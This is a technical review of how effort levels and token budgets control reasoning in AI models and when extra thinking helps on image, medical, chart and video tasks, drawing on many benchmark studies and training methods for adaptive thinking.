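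GPT-5.1 accepts effort levels instead of token budgets, so the gateway converted each requested limit into a level. All three limits produced almost the same amount of thinking. A developer who raised the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens would have received almost no extra reasoning and no error message.

Nothing enforced the limit for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are open-weight models that other companies can host. Their results show what happens when a service accepts a limit without applying it. They are not evidence that Qwen3's forced stop fails, because it evidently wasn't running.

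Kraishan doesn't report the size of the overruns, but the overall averages imply a minimum. Calls within the limit used at most 1,024 tokens each, so the calls over the limit must have averaged at least about 1,600 tokens for Qwen3 and 1,700 for DeepSeek-R1, overruns of at least 56% and 66%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how far, on average, a model misses a token budget written into the prompt. On text-only school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 (69% too many) and 735 when asked for 1,024 (28% too few). The model mostly wrote as much as the problem seemed to require, and its accuracy was about the same at each budget. These figures are averages over all requests, so they don't show how large the worst overruns were.

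### Does a higher level produce more thinking?

The closest evidence for images comes from *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026). Liu, who works at Google, showed Gemini models drawings such as grids of connected points and asked counting questions, for example how many routes lead from one corner to another. Each model received the same questions at every effort level, and average token use rose with each increase in level. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 1,800 tokens at minimal, 7,000 at low and 25,400 at high. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,700 at low, 13,200 at medium and 27,400 at high.

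These counts include the visible answer. At the minimal setting, Gemini 3.6 Flash used no thinking tokens, so all 1,800 were visible text, including the requested description of the drawing. The average for Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting excludes the 23% of calls that failed to return at first. If those calls involved unusually long reasoning, the true average is higher.

Other tests of commercial models also show increases. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tests agents on spatial tasks, and *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) has models play tic-tac-toe.

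| Model and task | Tokens counted | Lowest level tested | Highest level tested | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, counting in drawings | Thinking and answer | 1,800 (minimal) | 25,400 (high) | 14.1 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, counting in drawings | Thinking and answer | 5,700 (low) | 27,400 (high) | 4.8 times |
| Claude Opus 5, spatial tasks | All output per task | 73,200 (low) | 249,900 (max) | 3.4 times |
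| GPT-5 Nano, tic-tac-toe | All output per move | 1,055 (low) | 7,248 (high) | 6.9 times |
| GPT-5 Mini, tic-tac-toe | All output per move | 351 (low) | 1,899 (high) | 5.4 times |

*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found in a text-only test that the average number of reasoning tokens never fell when the effort level rose. But the amounts differed greatly between makers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens at max, while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at xhigh.

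All of these results are averages. None of the tests reports how often a higher level produced more thinking on the same question, and no such figure appears to exist for a commercial model on images. One text-only result suggests that a higher level could often fail to produce more thinking. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 dilemmas 40 times at each of five effort levels. The model never thought at the two lowest levels. At the highest, it thought on only about a fifth of requests, which was enough to raise the average.

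Researchers also disagree about what effort levels do to easy questions. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that gpt-oss models reasoned for about as long on simple arithmetic at high effort as at low. They conclude that the level works like an upper limit, which reasoning on an easy question never reaches. Sun and colleagues conclude that it works more like a multiplier. They looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every level, so it didn't need the extra effort. On command-line tasks, going from low to xhigh still multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

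The difference may come from the tasks, since a model has little left to do after adding two numbers, while an agent can always run another check. For a developer whose images vary in difficulty, the multiplier is the safer assumption because it implies that high effort can raise the cost of easy images too.

Lowering the effort level doesn't guarantee a smaller bill in such tasks. On tasks it had solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. In one version of *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests tool use, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 11,652 at high. Those token counts include failed attempts, so they measure the total tokens needed to get a task done, not the amount of thinking in each response.

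Small differences between levels are hard to interpret. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran each of 30 competition mathematics problems through Claude Sonnet 5 five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. High is the default, and Anthropic promises identical behaviour in both cases. Yet the calls with an explicit setting cost an average of 8.0 cents and the others 7.0 cents, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents.

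Moon's test can't show whether the settings differ. Each call with the explicit setting was queued before its counterpart, and with only 30 problems, any difference could be due to chance. Costs also varied widely within a setting. At explicit high effort, the median call cost 4.2 cents and the most expensive 58.7 cents. A developer comparing two levels with one call each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the level.

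### What a developer can read back

The count of thinking tokens is the number to log for each request. Claude's API reports it in `thinking_tokens` and gives the total for thinking and answer together in `output_tokens`. In an example from Anthropic, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens were thinking, so about 36 were not. Google reports thinking tokens in `thoughtsTokenCount` and answer tokens in another field, so a developer has to add them to get the billed output. Someone who used the same formula for both services would get one of the totals wrong.

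A summary of the reasoning can't replace the count of thinking tokens, because its length doesn't reliably follow the length of the full reasoning. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that the reasoning text returned by OpenAI and Claude models didn't get longer as the reasoning did. A 200-word summary could summarize 500 thinking tokens or 20,000. Google's budgets and levels apply to the full reasoning, so readers can't tell from a summary's length whether the model kept to them.

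The reported token counts have had problems too. Nous Research found that Claude's count covered only the returned text, while some other models reported more reasoning tokens than total output tokens. Anthropic now says its count reflects the full reasoning, but customers can't check this because they never see the original reasoning text. Sun and colleagues argue that companies should make their charges for reasoning tokens verifiable.

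Moon notes that a response with no thinking block and a zero or missing token count could mean either that thinking was disabled or that it was available and the model did not use it. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they log the requested setting with the count.

The count also arrives too late to stop an overlong response. When Claude sends its answer piece by piece, the API includes the thinking count only in the final update. A developer can use the count to find past overruns and adjust the settings, but only the output cap limits the cost of a request while it is running.

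## Which image tasks gain from thinking?

Thinking helps most with image questions that still need work after the model has read the picture, such as calculating from a chart or counting routes through a diagram. It helps much less when the hard part is seeing the right detail. Radiology questions are often hard in this way, which may explain why Hong and colleagues found only small gains from thinking in Seed1.5-VL and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

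### Radiology with thinking on and off

The study, published in November 2025, used 2,245 questions about 314 head, chest and abdominal scans. Of the questions, 1,192 were closed, with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the spleen is a normal size. The other 1,053 were open, such as where a lesion is. The models also wrote short captions for 2,000 other radiology images.

A separate language model judged the open answers and scored each caption in two ways. For concept detection, it counted how many of the medical concepts listed for the image appeared in the caption. For caption quality, it rated how closely the caption's meaning matched a reference caption, on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column of the table shows the change in score divided by the added response time.

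| Task | Model | Score, thinking off | Score, thinking on | Seconds, off | Seconds, on | Points per added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | Seed1.5-VL | 75.87 | 76.03 | 0.94 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| Closed questions | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72.12 | 72.93 | 1.56 | 4.06 | 0.32 |
| Open questions | Seed1.5-VL | 51.47 | 51.57 | 0.80 | 10.48 | 0.01 |
| Open questions | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 46.72 | 46.15 | 1.55 | 6.62 | −0.11 |
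| Concept detection | Seed1.5-VL | 46.32 | 47.42 | 0.95 | 4.09 | 0.35 |
| Concept detection | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 46.63 | 47.57 | 1.75 | 9.60 | 0.12 |
| Caption quality | Seed1.5-VL | 36.50 | 37.78 | 0.95 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Caption quality | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 34.68 | 37.12 | 1.75 | 9.60 | 0.31 |

With thinking on, Seed answered one more of the 1,053 open questions correctly and took 13 times as long. Gemini answered six fewer correctly and took four times as long. Such small differences in correct answers could easily come from chance, because the models generate text partly at random.

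Captions improved the most. Gemini's caption quality score rose by 2.4 points and its concept detection also improved, with thinking adding nearly eight seconds per image for the two tasks combined. If the published scores are ratings expressed as percentages, Gemini's average caption rating rose only from about 1.04 to 1.11 out of 3. Three medical imaging professionals checked the judge's ratings, and 70% of the ratings matched their own.

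The results of Hong and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that thinking offers a noticeable advantage only on more complex tasks. Both models did worse on open questions than on closed ones, yet thinking helped less with the open ones. The caption scores also don't measure accuracy, so a low score doesn't prove that captioning is harder. The concept detection score doesn't penalize wrong concepts, so thinking could raise it simply by making the captions longer.

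The results by question type are just as mixed. Thinking raised Gemini's accuracy on 8 of 11 types of closed question and Seed's on 5. On open questions, each model improved on only 4 of the 11 types. Some types have very few questions, so one or two answers can decide which mode scores higher. Only ten closed questions involve counting, for example.

Six of the study's thirteen authors list an affiliation with ByteDance, which makes Seed. This is a bigger concern when comparing Seed with Gemini than when comparing the same model with thinking on and off. Both models date from April 2025, and their makers have since released several newer ones. The Gemini model was the preview version that sometimes kept thinking with a budget of 0, so a few of its "off" answers may have involved thinking.

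### Less repeatable answers

Thinking also made the answers less consistent. When the models answered the closed questions three times, the share with three matching answers fell from 87.08% to 78.27% for Gemini, but only from 92.53% to 91.69% for Seed. The number of questions with differing answers rose from about 154 to about 259 for Gemini and from about 89 to about 99 for Seed.

Thinking gave Gemini only about ten more correct answers per run, but it also produced about 105 more unstable questions. If a model answers both "yes" and "no" to the same question, at least one answer is wrong, and a doctor who asks only once won't see the disagreement. A hospital could ask each question several times and send disagreements to a radiologist, but this would multiply the cost.

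The extra variation probably comes from the thinking. The model picks each thinking token partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion. Gemini averaged 381 thinking tokens on closed questions and Seed averaged 75. This fits the explanation, but two models are too few to test it.

### Did Seed think too little about captions?

Gemini used more thinking tokens on the tasks that the researchers consider more complex, averaging 381 on closed questions, 756 on open questions and 1,168 on captions. Seed averaged 75 on closed questions and 273 on open ones, but only about 106 on captions, or 141.6 when prompted to think carefully.

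Hong and colleagues suggest that the two models estimate the task's complexity differently. Training could produce this difference if longer reasoning rarely improved captions, and the prompt did ask for short ones. Seed also scored slightly higher than Gemini on caption quality with less than a tenth of the thinking tokens, so its low count is not in itself an error.

To show that Seed thought too little, a test would have to make it think for longer and find that its captions improved. The researchers report no caption scores for the longer thinking. A written request is also a weak way to control how long a model thinks, so the test doesn't show what Seed could have done with 1,000 tokens of thinking.

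Token counts are also a poor guide to waiting times across models. On open questions, Seed's 273 thinking tokens added 9.7 seconds (about 28 tokens per second), while Gemini's 756 added 5.1 seconds (about 149 per second).

### Other medical tests

More effort didn't help GPT-5 with difficult scans either. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested it on diagnosing 50 hard cases at three effort levels. It scored 25% at low, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while the average response time rose from 10.5 to 28.8 and then 65.6 seconds. A partly correct diagnosis earned half a mark, which is one percentage point. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%. The test didn't include a setting without thinking, and with only 50 cases it could have missed a modest gain.

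*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a written instruction instead of a thinking control. Models were given questions about 1,079 medical images and asked for either a direct answer or a step-by-step one. Asking for steps lowered accuracy by 0.47 points for GPT-5, 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5 often skipped the steps, and developers can't turn off Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking, so some "direct" answers probably involved hidden reasoning too.

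Some models gain from thinking on medical images. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) tests models on diagnoses that combine evidence from several images, and accuracy generally rose with more reasoning. Among Qwen3.5 models with more than 2 billion parameters, the larger ones gained more. The smallest Qwen3.5 models and the older Qwen3-VL models had small, unstable gains. The study concludes that extra thinking helps mainly when the model has already extracted the visual evidence reliably.

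### Larger gains on charts, diagrams and games

Newer tests on broader sets of images show clearer benefits. Thinking raised accuracy in 24 of the 25 configurations that Wang and colleagues tested. *S1Arena-MM* compares thinking on and off more cleanly, for 13 open-weight models on 40 kinds of image task, including charts, documents, memes and medical images. With thinking off, the researchers read the model's choice from its first answer token, so it could not reason in the visible answer. With thinking on, the model could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering.

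With thinking, all 13 models were more accurate on images, by 1.0 to 9.2 percentage points and by about 5 on average. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 64.8% to 70.6% with about 400 thinking tokens per question. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, gained the most, from 38.8% to 48.0%. These are averages over all 40 tasks, so they don't show for which kinds of image accuracy rose most.

Thinking helped Qwen3.8-27B even more in games that it played from screenshots, where each move affects the next. Its average progress in a set of browser games rose from 34.6% to 49.3%. It also used more thinking tokens, about 1,600 per decision across the games in the benchmark.

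Thinking often made the models' probabilities worse, however. *S1Arena-MM* measures them with the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over all options of (probability given to the option − correct value)²

The score adds the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 70%, its score is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. At 99%, the score is 1.96. Thinking worsened the score on images for 10 of the 13 models, even though all of them became more accurate. They probably became too confident in the answers they still got wrong. If so, a moderation system that sends doubtful images to a person would send a smaller share of its mistakes for review.

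Liu's counting test shows more directly which questions gain from thinking. The easiest task in the table is counting connected shapes in a small pixel image. Harder tasks include counting the ways to link all the points in a drawing without making a loop, for which a fast method exists, and counting the routes between two corners, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

| Model | Thinking level | Connected shapes | Harder counts, fast method | Harder counts, no fast method |
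|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Minimal | 95% | 29% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Low | 100% | 47% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | High | 100% | 68% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 100% | 69% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 100% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 100% | 92% | 83% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash used no thinking tokens at the minimal level, so comparing its first and last rows roughly shows the effect of turning thinking on. Thinking could add almost nothing to accuracy on the easy task, but it more than doubled accuracy on the harder ones.

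Thinking could help on the harder questions because the models could usually read the drawings. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 144 errors at the low thinking level, 115 of them after transcribing the drawing perfectly. The size of the answer affected accuracy most. Gemini 3.6 Flash had an even chance of being right when the answer was about 16 at the minimal level and about 8,000 at the high level.

Charts seem to follow the same pattern. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) compares both modes of one model on documents and reports that thinking did better on charts that require calculation, such as those in CharXiv, a set of charts from scientific papers. The advantage is less clear for other documents. The study also describes Qwen3-VL-Instruct as stronger than Qwen3-VL-Thinking on its document tests, although the two models were trained separately. A developer who only needs the printed total from a receipt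 has little reason to expect thinking to help.

In visual mathematics, thinking models scored about 11 points higher in the earlier MathVista comparison, but it too used separately trained models. *Think 360°* (2026), which tests how broadly models explore possible solutions to visual problems, found that thinking made Kimi-VL 2.6 times as accurate, but used 9.3 times as many tokens and took 26.7 times as long.

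*GIM* (2026) compares low and high thinking levels on text, image and PDF tasks that combine several skills. It reports gains on a scale of estimated ability, adjusted for question difficulty. The gains were about 0.7 for puzzles, planning and spatial tasks, and about 0.35 for geography, chemistry and biology. Moving from low to medium thinking helped somewhat more with text than with images or PDFs.

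### Small gains on perception

Thinking does little for questions that a model can answer from what is currently visible. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) tests nine pairs of thinking and non-thinking variants on questions about where things are in a video. For questions about the current view, thinking lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average, and accuracy fell in six of the nine pairs. For questions that required combining several frames, thinking raised accuracy by 3.9 points, with gains in eight pairs. In a video of a walk through a flat, thinking could help the model work out which room lies behind the kitchen, but probably not whether the chair now on screen is to the left of the table.

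Thinking can also make little difference when the answer depends on something that is too hard to see. In the video part of *S1Arena-MM*, models had to predict physical outcomes, such as whether two objects would touch or whether a car was about to crash. No model with thinking on exceeded 58% on either task, where guessing would give 50%. Another task asked how many times a person repeated an action. The best score for choosing the right range was 28.6% with thinking off and 30.2% with thinking on.

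These tasks may need better information about motion. If the model misses the moment when two objects touch, it can't infer from the remaining frames whether they touched.

### Errors inside the reasoning

A final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the steps needed to answer each of 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the steps, about four per question, and people corrected them. Each step involves knowledge (such as recalling a fact), perception (reading something from the picture), reasoning (drawing a conclusion), or a combination.

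The researchers then ran 14 models with thinking on, and a judge model compared their reasoning with the reference steps. Step precision is the share of a model's steps that match a necessary step. Step recall is the share of necessary steps that the model included. The table shows results for five of the models on image questions.

| Model | Source of the reasoning text | Correct answers | Step precision | Step recall |
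|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Thinking block | 70.6% | 23.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | Written on request | 67.9% | 39.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written on request | 65.4% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Returned by the API | 61.2% | 21.9% | 56.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | Thinking block | 53.9% | 20.4% | 40.8% |

Both wrong steps and correct but unnecessary ones lower precision, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the steps were wrong. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had the best accuracy of all 14 models, yet fewer than a quarter of its steps matched a necessary one.

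The models' figures aren't fully comparable. OpenAI and Google hide the original reasoning of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini, so Huang and colleagues asked these models to write their steps in the answer. A tidy explanation contains fewer detours than the original reasoning, which may explain these models' higher precision. Huang and colleagues also treat the text Claude returns as its actual reasoning, although Anthropic's API returns at most a summary.

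Huang and colleagues also looked for hallucinations, which are steps that contradict the picture, the facts or the earlier reasoning. Fewer than 15% of correct answers had one, compared with more than 30% of incorrect answers. Perception errors were the most common kind, but alone they were only weakly linked to wrong answers. Reasoning errors, alone or combined with perception errors, were linked to them much more strongly. In GLM-4.1V-Thinking, perception errors accounted for about half of the total hallucination score, and most of them were about where things were.

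Other studies of failed answers found that perception errors played a bigger role. They made up more than half of the failures in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) and were the largest group in *HopChain* (2026). The results can all be true, because a common type of error may often be harmless. In the chart example, the model chose the wrong shop because it misread South's last bar as 24 instead of 29. Had it misread the bar as 28, it would have calculated growth of 40% instead of 45% and still correctly chosen South.

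Counting perception errors only when they occur alone also probably understates their effect. If a misread bar leads to a faulty conclusion, the judge can record both a perception error and a reasoning error, and the two often occurred together in the wrong answers. The judge never saw the pictures, so it had to compare the reasoning with the written reference steps.

Longer reasoning contained slightly more hallucinations. The strongest correlations with length were 0.23 for reasoning errors and 0.13 for perception errors. Even a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation, so length alone is a poor predictor of errors. Every model had thinking on, so the study can't show how many of these errors a direct answer would have avoided.

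### Why more text may not repair a misread image

Extra thinking can correct a misreading if the model rechecks the image and detects the mistake. In a typical multimodal model, the vectors from the vision encoder stay in the input while the model generates text, so it can use them again at any step. But the encoder produces them only once, before the reasoning starts. If they don't capture a thin line or a faint shadow, further reasoning based on them can't recover it.

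The model's own text then makes an early mistake harder to undo. Once it has written that South sold 24, it can use that number in every later calculation without returning to the chart. *HopChain* describes reasoning that still looks coherent after such an error but leads to a wrong answer. In a medical case from Jiang and colleagues, a model treated two secondary features, a narrow angle at the front of the eye and deposits on the iris, as the main evidence. It wrongly diagnosed angle-closure glaucoma and chose the wrong treatment.

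Describing a picture in words can also leave out the detail that matters. In another of their cases, a model described the shape of a blood cell's nucleus but overlooked the granules around it. The granules were the defining feature, so more reasoning about the nucleus wouldn't have helped.

Some studies go further and argue that thinking makes models attend to images less well. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* found that attention to the image drops markedly as reasoning continues. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) found that models attend to the relevant parts of an image when they answer directly but shift to irrelevant parts when they reason. Answers were more often correct when models attended more to the relevant parts. *ThinkWise* (2026), which trains a model to choose when to think, calls reasoning that drifts from the visual evidence "ineffective deep reasoning".

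The evidence for this stronger claim is mixed. Attention measurements show where a model draws information from, but they don't prove that weaker attention caused the error. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, thinking models ignored relevant visual evidence less often than instruct models on MathVista (20.0% against 36.6%), but they invented visual details more often (14.8% against 11.2%). Huang and colleagues also found only a weak link between thinking length and perception errors, which suggests that longer thinking usually does little harm to perception.

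A misread image doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, partly because the answer may not depend on the written reasoning. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model can instead get from the image to an answer through learned associations. For the same reason, a correction in the reasoning might not change the answer.

Liu shows that an exact written description can help when a model has trouble reading an image. On large grids, Gemini 3.8 Flash could write a program to do the counting. It solved 57 of 60 problems when it was given such a description of the drawing, but only 6 when it had to read the drawing and write the program in one step. It could do the calculation but often missed lines in the picture, especially horizontal ones.

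Reading the same image again mostly repeated the mistakes. Liu had the model transcribe 96 new grids twice and check a close-up wherever the two versions disagreed. The final transcription was exact for 57 grids when both readings used the same upright image, and for 86 when the second reading used a copy rotated by 90 degrees. The two upright readings missed the same 113 lines, while an upright and a rotated reading had only 7 missed lines in common. For dense diagrams, a developer may therefore get more from a second view than from a higher thinking level. Liu used only computer-drawn images, so rotation may not help as much with photographs or medical scans.

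## Can a model learn which image questions need thinking?

Researchers have trained multimodal models to think more often on kinds of image task where thinking helps, such as visual mathematics, and less often on tasks such as reading printed text. There is much less evidence that, within one kind of task, these models think on the questions that need it. The examples below, R-4B, Omni-AutoThink, AdaThinking-E and L2T, are research models, and their developers don't describe selling any of them as a service. Employees of Tencent, Meituan or Huawei helped to build each one, but the methods used in these models may differ from those behind automatic thinking in Claude or Gemini.

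### Why training collapses into one mode

A model with automatic thinking usually chooses its mode at the start of its response. In the chart example, it has to decide whether to think about which shop grew fastest before it has calculated any growth rates. In training, it gets a reward only after it finishes, and one response can't show what the other mode would have produced.

GRPO compares several responses to the same question, so it can teach a model when to think only if the group includes both responses with thinking and direct answers. If a model thinks in 5% of its responses and each group has 16, about 44% of groups contain no thinking. As thinking gets rarer, fewer groups offer the comparison that could bring it back, and the model can end up never thinking. Direct answers can disappear in the same way.

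The direction of the collapse varies. Under plain GRPO, the model in *AdaThinking-E* soon answered every question directly. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO spreads credit over a response. The token that selects the mode is one of 50 in a short answer but one of 500 in a long one, so a good decision to think receives less credit. *Thinkless* (2025), a text-only study, had already proposed training that token separately from the rest of the response.

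R-4B's developers found that direct answers became rare when they trained with plain GRPO. *Omni-AutoThink* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that thought about every text question but about none that included pictures or sound.

Simpler methods also failed. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to think only if an audio question required it, the model used thinking for about 1% of both easy and hard questions. After they fine-tuned it on easy questions with direct answers and hard questions with written reasoning, it stopped thinking altogether.

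### R-4B practises both modes on every question

Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built R-4B in 2025 from a vision encoder and Qwen3-4B, a small text model. They first sorted millions of training questions with another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which answered each question that had a checkable answer eight times. Questions it got wrong every time went into the reasoning set, and the rest went into the direct set. It classified open-ended questions by whether they seemed to need reasoning.

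This procedure sorts questions by difficulty, not by how much thinking helps. A model could get a question about a blurred label wrong all eight times because the label is unreadable, however long it thinks.

The researchers then trained R-4B on 5.5 million examples with written reasoning and 10.9 million with an empty reasoning block. The model learned both modes but chose badly between them. On six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic, it averaged 42.0% when forced to answer directly and 56.1% when forced to think. When allowed to choose, it averaged 43.2%, because it usually answered directly.

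Reinforcement learning corrected this. For each question, the researchers added one marker to the prompt to produce a set of thinking responses and another to produce an equal number of direct ones, so every comparison included both modes. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) uses a similar technique for two styles of reasoning and also scores the opening marker separately.

Suppose three of four thinking responses are correct but only one of four direct responses is. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages total +2 for the thinking responses and −2 for the direct ones, so the comparison favours thinking. If all eight responses are correct, every advantage is zero, and the question does not train the model towards direct answers, which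 take less compute.

After this training, R-4B's automatic score on the six benchmarks rose to 57.0%, compared with 49.9% for direct answers and 58.1% for constant thinking. The direct score had also risen by almost eight points. Some of that gain may come from reasoning in the visible answer, as in the text models that Liu and Honavar studied.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, automatic | Accuracy, thinking | Tokens, automatic | Tokens, thinking |
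|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 83.6% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 66 | 394 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 71.5% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 996 | 1,136 |
| WeMath (visual mathematics) | 46.6% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 1,278 | 1,382 |

On OCRBench, R-4B averaged 57 tokens when answering directly and 66 in automatic mode. This suggests that in automatic mode it thought about only about 3% of the questions, if its responses had their usual lengths. It must have thought about most of the questions on the two mathematics benchmarks. On MathVista, it saved 12% of the tokens and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. On WeMath, it saved 8% and lost 3.0 points.

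The difference between benchmarks doesn't show that R-4B chose whether to think based on each individual question. Reasoning was included in 45% of its training examples on charts, but only 14% of those on text recognition. A model that had simply learned to think more often about charts than about printed text would produce much the same pattern.

Other measurements are mixed. *AdaThinking-E* reports that R-4B used thinking on 45% of the descriptive questions in CharXiv and 82% of the reasoning questions. Both sets are about scientific charts, so R-4B must have used more than the type of image to decide when to think. But on OCR-Reasoning, a set of difficult questions about images full of text, it thought only 33% of the time and got 22.2% right.

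### Omni-AutoThink adds sound

Yang and colleagues extended automatic thinking to audio, alone or combined with visual input. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 571,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions. Like R-4B, their model had to produce equal numbers of thinking and direct responses to each question. They judged each question's difficulty by its average reward and discarded half the responses to easy questions so that harder ones counted for more.

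A correct direct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −1, while a correct answer after thinking earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Gan and colleagues used the same values, but Yang and colleagues left out Gan's length limit on direct answers.

These values determine when thinking is worthwhile. If direct answers are correct with probability *p* and thinking answers with probability *q*, the average rewards are:

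Direct = 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

Thinking = *q*

Training favours thinking only if *q*, the accuracy with thinking, is greater than 3*p* − 1, where *p* is the accuracy of direct answers. When direct answers are right 60% of the time, thinking has to be right more than 80% of the time. If direct answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, no accuracy with thinking is high enough. Training would favour a direct answer even on a question where thinking raised accuracy from 70% to 95%, which a hospital might not want. If direct answers are right less than a third of the time, training favours thinking even if it never leads to a correct answer.

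Yang and colleagues tested the model on 3,600 multiple-choice questions at five levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running other models eight times on each question. The original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B almost always solved the level 1 questions. At level 4, a specialist model without reasoning usually failed and a reasoning model usually succeeded, so thinking is most likely to help there. At level 5, even the reasoning model usually failed.

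| Level | Images: thought | Images: correct | Audio: thought | Audio: correct | Audio and visual: thought | Audio and visual: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 88% | 17% | 98% | 16% | 92% |
| 2 | 67% | 61% | 37% | 91% | 24% | 86% |
| 3 | 69% | 59% | 60% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 4 | 72% | 42% | 69% | 49% | 30% | 61% |
| 5 | 64% | 32% | 71% | 38% | 23% | 46% |

The model's decisions about when to think matched question difficulty best on audio. On images, it used thinking on half of the easiest questions, which its predecessor could nearly always answer without thinking. With audio and visual input together, it used thinking on only 30% of the level 4 questions. Results by difficulty level are more informative than a benchmark average, but they can't show which questions the model chose to think about within each level.

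The adaptive model's accuracy was higher than the original model's, rising from 65% to 73% on audio, from 52% to 56% on images and from 48% to 69% on the two together. On images, the larger Qwen3-Omni scored 62% without thinking, although Yang and colleagues write that their model surpasses it. On text, the adaptive model scored 66%, while the model trained with plain GRPO, which had collapsed into always thinking, scored 82%.

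In the same test, R-4B used thinking on 55% to 59% of the image questions at every level. This flat rate is only weak evidence against R-4B, because the test may have mishandled the model's prompts or answers. Its accuracy was only 20%, while its developers report 68.1% on MMMU, one of the two sources of these questions.

### AdaThinking-E rewards indecision, then decision

*AdaThinking-E* deals with documents and lets the model choose freely between thinking and answering directly during reinforcement learning. Its developers first fine-tuned the model on both kinds of response to every question, so that it wouldn't start with a preference for either. Each response began with a token that selected the mode.

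The method then rewards the model according to its uncertainty at that one token. If the model gives thinking a probability *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy *H* is 1 when the two modes are equally likely, 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%, and 0.08 at 99%. Early in training, the reward favours high entropy, so the groups contain both modes. From about 40% of the way through, it increasingly favours low entropy, so the model settles on one mode for a given question.

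Another part of the reward favours the mode that was correct more often within the group. If both modes do badly, it favours thinking. If they do similarly well, it favours a direct answer, unless both are highly accurate and the model already uses one mode much more often, in which case training preserves that habit. For example, a group might contain 13 correct answers out of 15 with thinking and one out of one without. Direct answering has the higher accuracy here, but a single answer is too little evidence for a change.

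Both phases matter. When the developers rewarded high entropy throughout, the model used thinking on 76% of the questions in ChartQA, an easier set of chart questions, but on only 48% of those in OCR-Reasoning. When they rewarded low entropy throughout, it never used thinking, and its OCR-Reasoning score was 18.7% instead of 26.5%.

The next table shows the version based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its last column gives the score we'd expect if the model thought about the same share of questions but picked them at random. This expected score equals the direct score plus that share of the difference between the fixed modes' scores.

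| Benchmark | Direct | Thinking | Automatic | Share with thinking | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 24% | 88.4% |
| CharXiv, descriptive | 82.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 11% | 82.7% |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 55.2% | 56.2% | 56.7% | 27% | 55.5% |
| OCR-Reasoning | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.5% | 62% | 24.4% |

The automatic mode beat random choice by 0.7 to 2.1 points, which suggests that the model distinguishes between questions within a benchmark. This is the most encouraging evidence from the four projects, but it is indirect. The differences are small, and chance could explain some of them. Late in training, the model also gets little practice in the mode it wouldn't choose, which could lower its scores when researchers force that mode.

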